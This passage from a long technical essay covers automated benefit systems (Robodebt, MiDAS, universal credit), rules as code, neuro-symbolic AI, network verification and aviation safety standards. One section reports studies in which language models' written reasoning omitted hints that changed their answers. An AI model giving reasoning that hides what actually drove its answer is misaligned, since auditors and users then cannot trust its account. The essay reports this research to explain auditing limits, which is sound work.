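The agency first asked the person to prove that the reported income was right. If they couldn't, it demanded the money. Some of these fortnights were years earlier, because the scheme covered income as far back as 2010–11.

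In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights, and receives A$500 for each. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. At that income the benefit would be A$50, so the system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

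Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. For anyone else, it can count wages earned in fortnights when they received no benefits as income in fortnights when they did. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later royal commission, writes on Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year doesn't match the tax year.

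According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The scheme stopped after a test case by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken. Victoria Legal Aid's *'I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice'* (2019) reports that the government conceded in November 2019 that averaging was unlawful. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* quotes the finding that it was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense" to conclude that Amato owed a debt.

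The government cancelled the debts, returned the money and agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. A royal commission later called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

### An audit that passed

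An inference trace for the woman in the example would fit on a few lines, and anyone could repeat the arithmetic. An auditor would find that the trace matched the agency's business rules. But those rules did not match the law, so the system would pass verification and fail validation, as those terms were used for the pump controller.

An audit much like this took place in early 2017, when Australia's acting Ombudsman investigated the system after public complaints. iTnews' *Ombudsman finds DHS 'deficient' in Centrelink data matching* reports that the office examined the business rules and was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department at the time. The Ombudsman criticised the system's usability, transparency and testing, but concluded that it complied with the legislation. The system ran for more than two further years.

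The fault was visible in the trace, which would have contained an income of A$1,000 for a fortnight in which the woman had reported none. The only source for that figure was a division by 26. A lawyer who knew that the Act required actual fortnightly income could have objected at once. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the system was built, that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation.

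That warning did not reach the cabinet committee that approved the scheme. The royal commission found that officials gave the Ombudsman the 2014 advice with a false explanation that the scheme had changed since then. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and another had misled a partner department in 2015. Better traces could not have made up for the missing legal advice.

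The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made recommendations about both problems. It said agencies should make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and it proposed a body to audit automated decisions. It also recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on that point.

### MiDAS: fraud inferred from silence

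Michigan's unemployment agency had already made a similar mistake. From October 2013 to August 2015, its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) checked claimants' reports against employers' records for discrepancies and decided many fraud cases without human review. In some cases it spread the quarterly pay reported by an employer evenly over the weeks of the quarter, which produced the same false discrepancies as in Australia.

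MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire and, unlike Robodebt, inferred fraud if no reply arrived within about ten days. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. The state demanded repayment, added penalties of up to four times that amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated decisions and found that 93% were wrong. Its completed review in 2017 found that 85% of 40,195 automated decisions were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. Staff involvement evidently reduced errors, but far too many remained. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed victims to sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

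A trace of a typical decision would have had three steps: the figures differ, the claimant did not reply, so the claimant committed fraud. The last step is unsound, because fraud requires intent and people fail to answer letters for many reasons. Anyone who looks at the rule can see this error without consulting a statute, unlike the error in Robodebt's averaging. But for nearly two years the agency used the rule to decide cases without human review.

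### Johnson: a lawful reading of an irrational rule

Robodebt's business rules conflicted with the legislation. In the English case, the program applied the regulations correctly, and the judges found the fault in the regulations themselves.

Universal credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. Each claimant has a monthly assessment period, whose start depends on the day they claimed. The system adds up the pay received in that period, subtracts a work allowance that some claimants may keep, and reduces the benefit by a percentage of the rest. The percentage was 63% at the time. With pay $E$ and allowance $W$, the reduction is

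$$0.63 \times \max(0,\; E - W)$$

Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, earned £472 a month, paid on the last working day. Her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. When the last day of a month fell on a weekend or bank holiday, her employer paid her early, so one period contained two salaries and the next contained none. With the £192 allowance cited in the case, two months' reductions come to:

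| | First period | Second period | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One salary in each | £176.40 | £176.40 | £352.80 |
| Two salaries, then none | £473.76 | £0 | £473.76 |

The difference of £120.96 is 63% of one work allowance, which is unused because there is no pay to set it against. This happened four times in 2018, for a total loss of about £484, close to the £500 a year that Johnson described. The swings in payment also led one of the other three claimants to fall behind with her rent and rely on food banks, and another to turn down a promotion.

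In 2019 a lower court ruled that the department had misread the regulations, which require income "in respect of" a period to be "based on" the amounts received in it. The judges thought this wording allowed adjustments. In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal disagreed and accepted the department's reading, partly because Parliament had intended a computer to do the calculation. But it still found against the department, because the refusal to make an exception for such a common and predictable problem was irrational, meaning no reasonable minister could have made that choice. The problem possibly affected 85,000 people.

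The department had argued that changing the program would cost at least £7.35 million and correcting a case by hand would take an hour and a half. The judges did not accept that a system able to handle so many other circumstances could not recognise a salary paid a day or two early. The government did not appeal and amended the regulations in November 2020 so that officials could move such a payment into another period.

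Testers could have found this problem before launch, without legal theory, by changing only the date of one claimant's claim and comparing the totals for a year. The case of one claimant's sister comes close to this comparison, since her assessment period began on the 15th and she never had the problem. An SMT solver could search automatically for pairs of claims that differ only in date and give different totals. But someone must first decide that the claim date should not affect a year's benefit, and nothing in the department's planning papers suggests that ministers considered this.

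An arbitrary result does not always make a rule unlawful. In *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021), the same court considered the case of a woman who worked 16 hours a week at the minimum wage, enough to exempt her from a cap on benefits. Her employer paid her every four weeks, so most monthly assessment periods contained pay for 64 hours, while the threshold was equivalent to about 69. The system therefore treated her as earning too little in eleven months out of twelve. The court held that this was lawful. Both cases arise from the same mismatch between pay dates and assessment periods, and nobody could have predicted by analysing the program that the judges would decide them differently.

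### The case for rules as code

Supporters of rules as code want governments to publish laws in a form computers can run, alongside the ordinary text. They can fairly reply that readable rules helped people find and fix these faults. In its declaration, the Federal Court identified the exact step that made the Australian debts invalid, which was averaging earnings without evidence that they were steady. In the English case, the lawyers could calculate what each claimant lost, and the government could repair the problem with a narrow exception.

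Learned models make this harder. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used one to select childcare benefit claims for checking, and its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials who received a high-risk case did not get the reasons for its score. A neural network trained on Robodebt's past decisions could have reproduced many of the false debts without containing a division by 26 that a lawyer could challenge.

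Rules as code is also meant to link every step of a program to its legal authority, which Robodebt did not do. In Catala, a programming language that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko presented in 2021, a lawyer and a programmer go through the law together, article by article, and write each piece of code directly under the article it implements. Anyone writing Robodebt this way would have had to identify the article of law that the averaging step implemented.

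Catala also handles exceptions more directly than the Nationality Act program did. A rule can have a default value and a list of exceptions, and the program uses the default unless an exception applies. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program reports a conflict instead of choosing one. In universal credit, the default would be that pay counts in the period when it arrives, and the 2020 amendment could be added as an exception for salaries paid early without changing the rest of the code.

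The researchers who encoded France's family benefits found an error in the official program. In later work on French housing benefits, Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024) found several ambiguous dates. A typical problem is what "one month after 31 January" means, since there is no 31 February. Universal credit's regulations set a date for such cases, though not an obvious one. If a claim begins on the 30th, the February period begins on the 27th, or on the 28th in a leap year.

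Other trials have been less encouraging. Witt, Huggins and colleagues asked legally trained people to encode the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. They reported in 2023 that checks on the code made the versions more alike but left disagreements that needed legal judgement. In a 2024 study by Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 15 teams, six of which included legal experts, turned a US bankruptcy law into software. Most of the resulting tools gave incorrect legal advice, often by applying too harsh a standard, and the participants did not notice. A link from a piece of code to the correct article of law is therefore weak evidence that the code is right.

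### Language models as drafters

Encoding a law by hand is slow, so researchers have tried having language models write the first draft. In 2023, Janatian, Westermann and colleagues had GPT-4 turn legislation into step-by-step questions for a legal help tool. In a blind comparison, reviewers rated 60% of its versions as equal to or better than those written by people. In 2025, a team at Georgetown University tested language models on the rules of US food and health benefits. The models could extract rules from policy documents and help write code, but they made errors and left things out. They did better when the team supplied the official text and a template, but people still had to check the results.

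Models have improved greatly since these trials, so they would probably make fewer mistakes now. Because drafts are cheap, an agency can also now afford to have several models and a human team encode the same regulation separately. It could then use a solver to search for a claimant whom the versions treat differently, much as Margrave compares two access policies. A lawyer would then decide that specific case, which is much easier than reviewing thousands of lines of code.

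This comparison would find only the points on which the drafts differ. Several models could easily misread a rule in the same way, or all correctly encode an irrational rule. Even a disagreement it did find could be hard to settle. For example, an agency that adopted the 2019 court's reading of the universal credit regulations would have had to reverse it 17 months later.

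## When a neural network supplies the facts and rules decide

The benefit systems started from facts that were already words and numbers, such as a date of birth or a year's pay, but a self-driving car starts from camera images, which are grids of brightness values. Nobody has managed to write rules that reliably recognise a pedestrian in such a grid, so engineers train a neural network to do it and apply rules to its output. Researchers call such combinations of networks and logic neuro-symbolic. The same design suits aircraft that have to find a runway by camera and programs that look for tumours in scans.

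Suppose the network outputs "pedestrian ahead" and a rule makes the car brake whenever a pedestrian is ahead. The one-line inference trace shows that the brake rule fired because "pedestrian ahead" was true. It accurately records what the rule did, but it starts at the network's output. An auditor who wants to know why the network detected a pedestrian has only the network's arithmetic to examine.

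### How an error passes through valid logic

If one scene in 100 has a pedestrian ahead, then 100,000 scenes include 1,000 with a pedestrian and 99,000 without. Suppose the network reports 99% of the pedestrians and falsely reports one in 0.5% of the scenes without any. The car then brakes for 990 pedestrians, doesn't brake for the other ten, and brakes in 495 scenes with no pedestrian. A third of its 1,485 braking decisions therefore have a valid trace that starts from a false fact. The ten missed pedestrians leave no trace of a braking decision, much like the patients for whom the amiodarone alert never fired.

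Some systems pass probabilities to the rules instead of a plain yes or no. DeepProbLog, a logic programming language, treats a network's outputs as facts that are true with some probability. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give an example in which the network puts the probability of a red light at 0.9 and of a pedestrian at 0.2. If the car must stop for either, and the two are independent, the probability that it must stop is

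$$1 - (1-0.9)(1-0.2) = 0.92$$

The logic adds no error of its own, but the result is only as good as the 0.9 and the 0.2.

Some of the network's errors don't change the decision. If the network misses a crossing pedestrian but detects the red light, the car still stops. This is good for safety, but it hides the error from anyone who checks only the decisions.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

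Such hidden errors can become systematic, depending on how developers train the network. Marking every pedestrian and traffic light in thousands of images is expensive, so developers often label each image only with the correct action. Training then adjusts the network until the rules produce that action. Marconato and colleagues describe a fault called a reasoning shortcut, in which the system gives correct answers and obeys its rules but has learned the wrong concepts.

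In the driving example, the network may learn to report a red light when it sees a pedestrian, and a pedestrian when it sees a red light. The car must stop for either, so every decision is still correct, even if the training images cover every combination of lights and pedestrians. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its trace lists a red light as the reason.

The fault becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the concepts with different rules. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) gives the example of an ambulance whose new rule lets it ignore red lights in an emergency. If its network confuses pedestrians with red lights, the ambulance will drive on when people are in the road, even though an auditor who reads the rule will find nothing wrong with it.

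Researchers usually study shortcuts with pairs of handwritten digits. The network reads the two digits, a rule adds them, and each pair in the training data is labeled only with its sum. Suppose the training data have just two examples, a 4 and a 5 labeled 9, and a 3 and a 2 labeled 5. The network can read the 4 and the 5 in ten ways that add up to 9, and the 3 and the 2 in six ways that add up to 5. So 60 combinations of readings fit the data, but only one is correct. For example, the network could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6.

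Two more examples remove the ambiguity. If a pair of 5s has the label 10, the network has to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well. If a 5 and a 3 have the label 8, it also has to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2.

More data helps only if it contains the right combinations. In a harder version of the task, the training pairs are always two even digits or two odd ones. The even pairs are 0 and 6, 2 and 8, 4 and 6, and 4 and 8. A network that reads 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 as 5, 6 as 5 and 8 as 7 gets all four sums right, but it answers 4 instead of 2 when it is shown a 0 and a 2.

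For some rules, no amount of data on final answers can show that the network reads the facts correctly. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) mentions a rule that tests whether two bits differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gives the right answer for all four pairs of bits.

### How often shortcuts occur and what prevents them

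In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) trained DeepProbLog on the task with even and odd pairs, for which they count 49 possible shortcuts. Over ten runs, it identified 8% of the digits correctly on average, slightly worse than guessing. But the task's designers chose the training pairs to encourage shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues report many cases of shortcuts in research benchmarks and say it is difficult to gauge how often they occur in real applications.

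Andolfi and Giunchiglia address this by labelling a few examples of each concept. Their network turns every image into a list of numbers and assigns the image to the concept whose labelled examples are closest. Training adjusts the network to satisfy the rules while keeping similar images together. They tested this on the digits, on a puzzle about coloured shapes, and on dashcam images with 21 concepts, such as "red light" and "person". The driving scores are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of reported concepts that are right with the share of concepts actually present that the network finds.

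| Task | Labelled images | DeepProbLog alone | With labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, accuracy | 10 | 8% | 97% |
| Coloured shapes, accuracy | 9 | 39% | 94% |
| Driving, F1 | 126 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Ten labelled images were enough to nearly solve the digit task. The driving score doubled but remained very poor, and the gain was smaller than the variation between runs.

One older remedy trains the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts, another encourages it to use all the concepts equally often, and a third labels every example of a few concepts. On the digits, none of these alone raised DeepProbLog's F1 score above 0.1, but all three together raised it to 0.98. Developers can also add rules. For example, a rule that forbids red and green lights together stops the network from reporting a pedestrian as a red light when the pedestrian crosses at a green one. In Marconato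 and colleagues' overview, however, every remedy tested on the real driving images fell short, including full labelling of the concepts.

An auditor can't find a shortcut by measuring how often the decisions are right. The rules and training combinations can be analysed for shortcuts before training, and Bortolotti and colleagues provide a tool that estimates how many there are. But *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. An auditor can also train several networks on the same task and compare the concepts they output. If the concepts differ, at least one network is wrong, but if they match, the networks may all have made the same mistake.

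The most direct check is to compare the network's concepts with human labels on a sample of images. This takes far less work than labelling the whole training set, and an auditor who wants to rely on the traces should probably insist on it.

### What a solver can prove about the network

Testing a network on a sample of images gives only an error rate. Verification tools can prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a given range. The collision-avoidance properties could be stated as ranges because phrases such as "close and straight ahead" translate into ranges of distance and angle.

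For images, the usual property is local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular image $x$ never change the network's answer. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel, the tool has to prove

$$\text{if } |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i, \text{ then } \mathrm{class}(x') = \mathrm{class}(x)$$

Modern tools do this mainly by calculating ranges. Suppose one unit computes $2a - b$, where $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The total lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Since it is always positive, the unit passes it on, and the tool can ignore the mode in which the unit outputs zero. When a range includes zero, the tool either continues with a rougher estimate or splits the problem into two cases, as Reluplex did. The errors in rough estimates build up from layer to layer, which is one reason deep networks are difficult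 to verify.

These methods have improved a lot since Reluplex took hours on networks with about 13,000 weights. In 2022, the yearly competition for verification tools included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The test properties involved changes that ranged from changing one pixel to slightly changing every pixel, and the best tools settled some of these properties. Language models are still far out of reach. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls them intractable for these methods without a great deal of simplification. It also describes SEVIN, a tool that checks image-based controllers in under a second per property by working with a compressed description of the image that is 600 times smaller. SEVIN's guarantees therefore depend on how well that description represents real images.

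A robustness proof covers only tiny variations of one image, so it doesn't cover the same pedestrian one step later or carrying an umbrella. It also doesn't show that the original answer was right. If the network misses a pedestrian, a tool may prove that it still misses them when the brightness changes slightly.

Engineers would rather prove that the network reports a pedestrian whenever the image contains one. To state this property, they would need a formula over pixel values that is true for exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. As Marconato and colleagues note, people can't in practice write down such concepts by hand, which is why developers use a network. Some researchers use a second trained network to define "pedestrian" and prove properties relative to that definition. If the second network has learned the wrong concept, the proof doesn't show that the first network reports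 actual pedestrians.

Even human labels don't provide a clear definition. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two images from the driving dataset with people crossing the road. The annotators marked a pedestrian in only one, because in the other the car was stopping for a red light. In this dataset, "pedestrian" seems to mean "pedestrian who is the reason for stopping", which a safety engineer would not assume.

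### Rules and networks on the same data

Hand-written rules have not matched neural networks at recognising images or speech. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), who build rule learners themselves, say in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* that neural methods are best at perception.

The gap is often much smaller for tables of data, where each column already has a meaning. In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie trained neural networks on two medical datasets and extracted rules from the networks. They then looked for rules to remove, since some were redundant or harmful.

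| Dataset | Network | All extracted rules | Selected rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94% | 89% (14 rules) | 92% (4 rules) |
| Diabetes | 77% | 72% (31 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |

A doctor could read the four rules in a minute, and using them lowers accuracy by two percentage points. But the breast cancer dataset has only 569 cases, and the researchers tried 469 combinations of rules to remove. If they evaluated these combinations on the same patients as the final model, the 92% figure is somewhat too high.

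The program trains a decision tree to imitate the network and takes the rules from that tree. Like other after-the-fact explanations, the rules can therefore be wrong about a particular decision by the network. It is safer to discard the network and use the rules instead, and the researchers' final model predicts from the rules alone.

A program can also learn rules directly. Each unit in Perreault and colleagues' networks represents an "and" or an "or". Each of its weights, between −1 and 1, is an estimate of how likely a condition, or its opposite, is to belong in the rule. One such network learned the winning lines in tic-tac-toe from finished boards labelled only by whether X had won. In another diabetes study, which Guo and colleagues cite, a logic-based network was 80.5% accurate, compared with 77.0% for a random forest.

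A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as a bird's wing colour, and then bases its answer on those alone. Guo and colleagues report that one such model scored 87.8% on a set of skin-lesion images and beat a standard image network. Requiring a model to use named concepts therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but a neural network still has to recognise those concepts in the image.

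### Language models that write the rules

A language model can supply symbols from text, as a vision network does from images. It translates a passage and a question into formulas, and a solver works out the answer. Guo and colleagues report that Logic-LM, a 2023 system of this kind, did 39.2% better on logic problems than the language model did when asked directly.

The solver rejects a formula with a syntax error, but it usually can't detect a formula with the wrong meaning. Suppose a manual says "run the pump only if the pressure is normal". The correct formula is "if the pump runs, the pressure is normal", but a model could easily write "if the pressure is normal, the pump runs". From that reversed formula, the solver can prove, with every step valid, that the pump must run at normal pressure even when the operator has pressed stop.

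SELP, a planning system for robots, reduces such errors by voting. It uses a language model to translate an instruction several times, groups the translations that are logically equivalent, and takes the largest group. According to Guo and colleagues, 98% of the translations are correct. That may be enough for a single instruction, but if errors were independent, a rulebook of 50 sentences would have only a 36% chance of being translated without error.

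SELP also blocks any plan that would break its formula, yet only 95.2% of its drone plans were safe. A faulty translation is one way an unsafe plan could get through. Newer language models probably make fewer mistakes, but the solver is no better at detecting those that remain.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) formally defines when an AI system may rely on a message. In the paper's example, a program checks a passport application and records that it is ready, but the applicant then edits a required field. The record is still true of the old draft, so a rule that relies on it would be judging the edited application by a fact about the earlier one. The framework therefore requires the system to check that the evidence is still current before acting. It doesn't verify the rules or the interpretation of each message, which whoever builds the software has to supply.

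The risk is much smaller if the problem is already stated in a formal language. AlphaGeometry, a 2024 system for geometry problems, uses a language model to suggest extra points and lines, and a symbolic program then searches for a proof. A bad suggestion does no more harm than a wrong guess at an invariant in the railway proofs.

### A solver's proof and a model's written reasoning

Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, without using a solver. This text looks like an inference trace and is often more readable, but it may not describe what actually produced the answer. An auditor can check a solver's proof line by line, and its conclusion follows from the formulas regardless of how the language model produced them.

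In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other cases, an auditor would have read a plausible argument that left out what had changed the answer.

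A less demanding test from the same year gave better results. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one film came out before another and then the reverse, and counted how often a model gave the same answer to both and justified each. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Such contradictions are easier to detect than an unmentioned hint, which leaves the reasoning consistent. The models in both tests are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. In 2026, Guo and colleagues still listed faithfulness as an open problem and called for standard ways to measure it.

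A model's written reasoning may contain information that a proof does not. If a model writes that it took "only if" to mean "if", a reader can spot the mistake. The solver's proof would not show it, because the proof starts from the finished formula. An audit log should therefore keep the original text, the model's reasoning, the formulas and the proof.

### Evidence from hospitals and robots

Guo and colleagues reviewed 150 papers on neuro-symbolic systems in fields such as medicine, finance and robotics. They rate designs in which a network supplies facts to rules as low on verification, because nobody can guarantee what the network will recognise, but high on traceability. They argue that an auditor can trace any error to either a wrong concept or a wrong rule. This is fair when there is an error to investigate, but a reasoning shortcut produces correct decisions, so no error prompts an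 investigation.

Some systems of this kind have performed well. One study combined GPT-4 with a rule-based expert system to extract information from medical scan reports. The combination had a perfect F1 score for deciding which cases belonged in a study, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4 alone. When attackers tried to manipulate the language model, RoboGuard, which checks robots' plans against safety rules, reduced the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out from 92% to 2.5%. In another study, two kinds of small laboratory robot had no collisions when a program calculated which positions they could reach.

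These results come from research studies, benchmarks and laboratory robots, which provide weaker evidence than years of practical use. The systems also benefit from rules in different ways. RoboGuard's rules restrict what a language model can make a robot do, so they can prevent harm even if nobody reads a trace.

The survey also reports that clinicians' trust rose from about 67% to 94% when neuro-symbolic explanations replaced purely neural ones. It attributes this finding to several studies but cites only one. Higher trust is useful only if the explanations are right, and a network with a reasoning shortcut can produce explanations that use proper medical language but are based on the wrong concepts. A better experiment would give clinicians some of these flawed explanations and count how many they reject.

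## How safety standards and regulators treat symbolic AI

The authorities that approve software for aircraft and trains judge it by the evidence that safety standards require from the developer, not by how much its users trust it. Any advantage for rule-based systems should therefore be visible in those standards. Hand-written rules do have an advantage, but mainly because the standards treat them as ordinary software. A rule-based system loses much of that advantage if a regulator classifies it as AI.

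### What airborne software has to prove

Most developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the same text as ED-12C. The standard sets five levels according to the worst effect a failure could have. The lowest, level E, has no objectives. The others differ in how thoroughly tests must exercise the code:

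| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement, every decision, and each condition's own effect |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No code coverage target |

Developers write high-level requirements, then refine them into low-level requirements that a programmer can turn directly into code. At levels A to C, they must link the requirements, code and tests in both directions. If a reviewer finds code with no matching requirement, the developer has to remove the code, write the missing requirement or show that the code can never run.

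This process could have caught the doubtful rule R6, which keeps the pump running at high pressure when sensor 1 has failed its self-test. If a programmer had added R6 without a higher-level requirement, it would be a derived requirement under DO-178C, and the developer would have to pass it to the safety engineers. An inference trace for R6 would not prompt that review.

The demand for each condition's own effect is known as modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For every condition in a decision, the tests must show that changing that condition alone can change the outcome. The pump should shut if *manual* is true, or if *high*, *s1* and *s2* are all true. Five tests are enough for these four conditions, instead of all sixteen combinations:

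| Manual | High | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Shut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | good | good | yes |
| no | no | good | good | no |
| no | yes | bad | good | no |
| no | yes | good | bad | no |
| yes | yes | bad | good | yes |

The second, third and fourth tests each change one condition from the first. The last changes only *manual* from the third.

These tests can still miss a dangerous fault. The engineer's tidied policy checks the pressure first and ignores the stop button when pressure is normal, yet it passes all five tests, which also achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. DO-178C reduces this risk by requiring testers to derive their tests from requirements, and a good test of "the button stops the pump whatever the sensors report" would include normal pressure. But a tester has to think of that case, whereas comparing the two decision diagrams finds the fault automatically.

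### How a decision diagram could meet DO-178C

Each node in a decision diagram checks only one condition, so MC/DC requires only that the tests take every branch. Five tests do this for the pump's diagram, one for each path.

Traceability is harder for a large diagram such as the collision-avoidance logic, where no requirement corresponds to a single node. The developer could instead treat the original table as the low-level requirement and show that the code matches it. Boniol and colleagues came close to this when they ran the code on every entry. But tests on table entries can't reach branches that run only on invalid input codes. DO-178C also requires robustness tests with abnormal inputs. These would cover some of those branches, and the developer would have to explain the rest.

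The developer also has to account for the program that generates the code, because an error in it could end up in the aircraft. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) describes a defined process in aviation for qualifying such tools, with the required level depending on the tool's potential effect on the software. A developer who independently checks all the generated code can avoid qualifying the generator. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, also allows formal proofs to replace some tests, so the emptiness checks on diagrams could count as evidence.

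A developer may prefer to keep the rules in a data file that a general inference engine reads. DO-178C allows the developer to verify such data separately if, among other things, all the behaviour that results from it can be verified. The pump's seven rules would easily meet this condition. A first-order rule set with function symbols might not, because its inferences may never finish.

### Why the same evidence is weak for a network

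DO-178C does not prohibit neural networks, but its usual coverage measures reveal little about them. The pump network's code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and a single input runs every line. The one branch replaces negative totals with zero, and with eight middle units, a single input will usually exercise both outcomes. The tester could report nearly full coverage after one test without knowing whether the button works.

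The developer could also declare the network's weights and constants to be low-level requirements, such as "multiply the third input by 0.27". The code would then trace perfectly to those requirements, but nobody could trace the 0.27 to a requirement about the button. Testing all sixteen possible inputs would make up for this, but this is practical only because the pump has so few.

Researchers are looking for other kinds of evidence. In a 2024 report, NASA listed some that developers could offer for a machine-learning component, but didn't specify how much would be enough for a given level of risk. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a report from the US Federal Aviation Administration, addresses a learned system at the highest assurance level. The report uses the Overarching Properties, which Tan lists as intent, correctness and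 innocuity. Roughly, the developer must show that the requirements capture what people want, that the product meets them, and that anything extra in it does no harm. These properties don't depend on linking requirements to lines of code, so they may suit neural networks better, though Tan notes that the report introducing them is not official guidance.

None of this shows that the requirements are right. DO-178C starts from the requirements that the aircraft's designers give the software team, which other processes have to validate. Tan makes the same distinction for automatic checks. In Tan's trial, an AI-written program for the shape of a wing spar passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt, but Tan does not claim that this makes the spar safe.

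### Europe's separate category for symbolic AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. Issue 02 covered only machine learning. In its announcement, EASA (2026) says the new draft adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and advanced automation that may have no human user present.

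The draft is not binding, and it doesn't treat all rule-based systems alike. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post summarising the draft's opening chapters, EASA distinguishes logic- and knowledge-based (LKB) AI from a traditional program in which people have written every rule into the code. A traditional program is fully traceable and can follow the ordinary software process. In an LKB system, an inference engine draws its own conclusions from a knowledge base, and EASA believes this requires new oversight.

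The draft therefore introduces LKB assurance alongside learning assurance, its equivalent for machine learning. Both move the emphasis from the code to the material that determines the system's behaviour. For machine learning that means the training data, and for LKB the knowledge base. Developers have to show that this material is correct, complete and representative, and that the system also works in situations it has not met before. The demands are similar, but the evidence would differ, as these examples illustrate:

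| Demand | Example for a neural network | Example for an LKB system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Labels match what the images show | Rules match the procedures or expert knowledge they encode |
| Complete | Data cover all the declared operating conditions | Some rule covers every situation under those conditions |
| Representative | Data resemble what the system will meet in service | Knowledge and test scenarios reflect real operations |
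| Works on new cases | High accuracy on data kept out of training | Right conclusions from untried combinations of facts |

Completeness is clearly easier to check in a knowledge base than in a collection of images. A checker such as COVER can search the knowledge base for gaps and conflicts, but no program can list everything missing from the images. Correctness is probably no easier to show for rules, since it often depends on the judgment of specialists who disagree, as they did over MYCIN's prescriptions.

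The inference engine also needs its own evidence, because different engines can draw different conclusions from the same knowledge. *Hybrid MKNF for Aeronautics Applications* (2026) describes a language that combines if-then rules with ontologies, which are formal descriptions of concepts and their relationships. The rules treat anything not known to be true as false, as the Nationality Act program did, while the ontologies leave it unknown. If a drone has no information about obstacles on its route, a rule that permits flight when there is no obstacle would let it fly, but an ontology alone would not support the conclusion that the route is clear. An assessor who reads only the knowledge base could miss this difference.

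### Declared conditions instead of traced requirements

EASA accepts that developers can't check every behaviour of a learning or reasoning system. As a partial substitute for traceability, it uses the operational design domain, a precise description of the conditions under which the AI has to work. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA calls this a "proxy". An auditor would then check whether an output came from within the declared conditions, even if nobody can trace it to a requirement.

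For machine learning, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the description also guides which data developers select and collect. The resulting process is shaped like a W instead of the traditional V, in which requirements run down one side and checks run up the other. *CoDANN II* (2021), a report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops machine learning for aircraft, shows the middle steps of the W: managing the data, training the model, verifying the training, and then implementing the model for the aircraft.

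This is sensible for a network that reads images but too lenient for some symbolic systems. If a knowledge base has a fixed set of yes/no inputs, a program can often compile it into a diagram and check every case, as Margrave did for an access policy with 50 inputs. A regulator could reasonably ask for such a proof whenever feasible, and accept the operational domain as a substitute only when it isn't.

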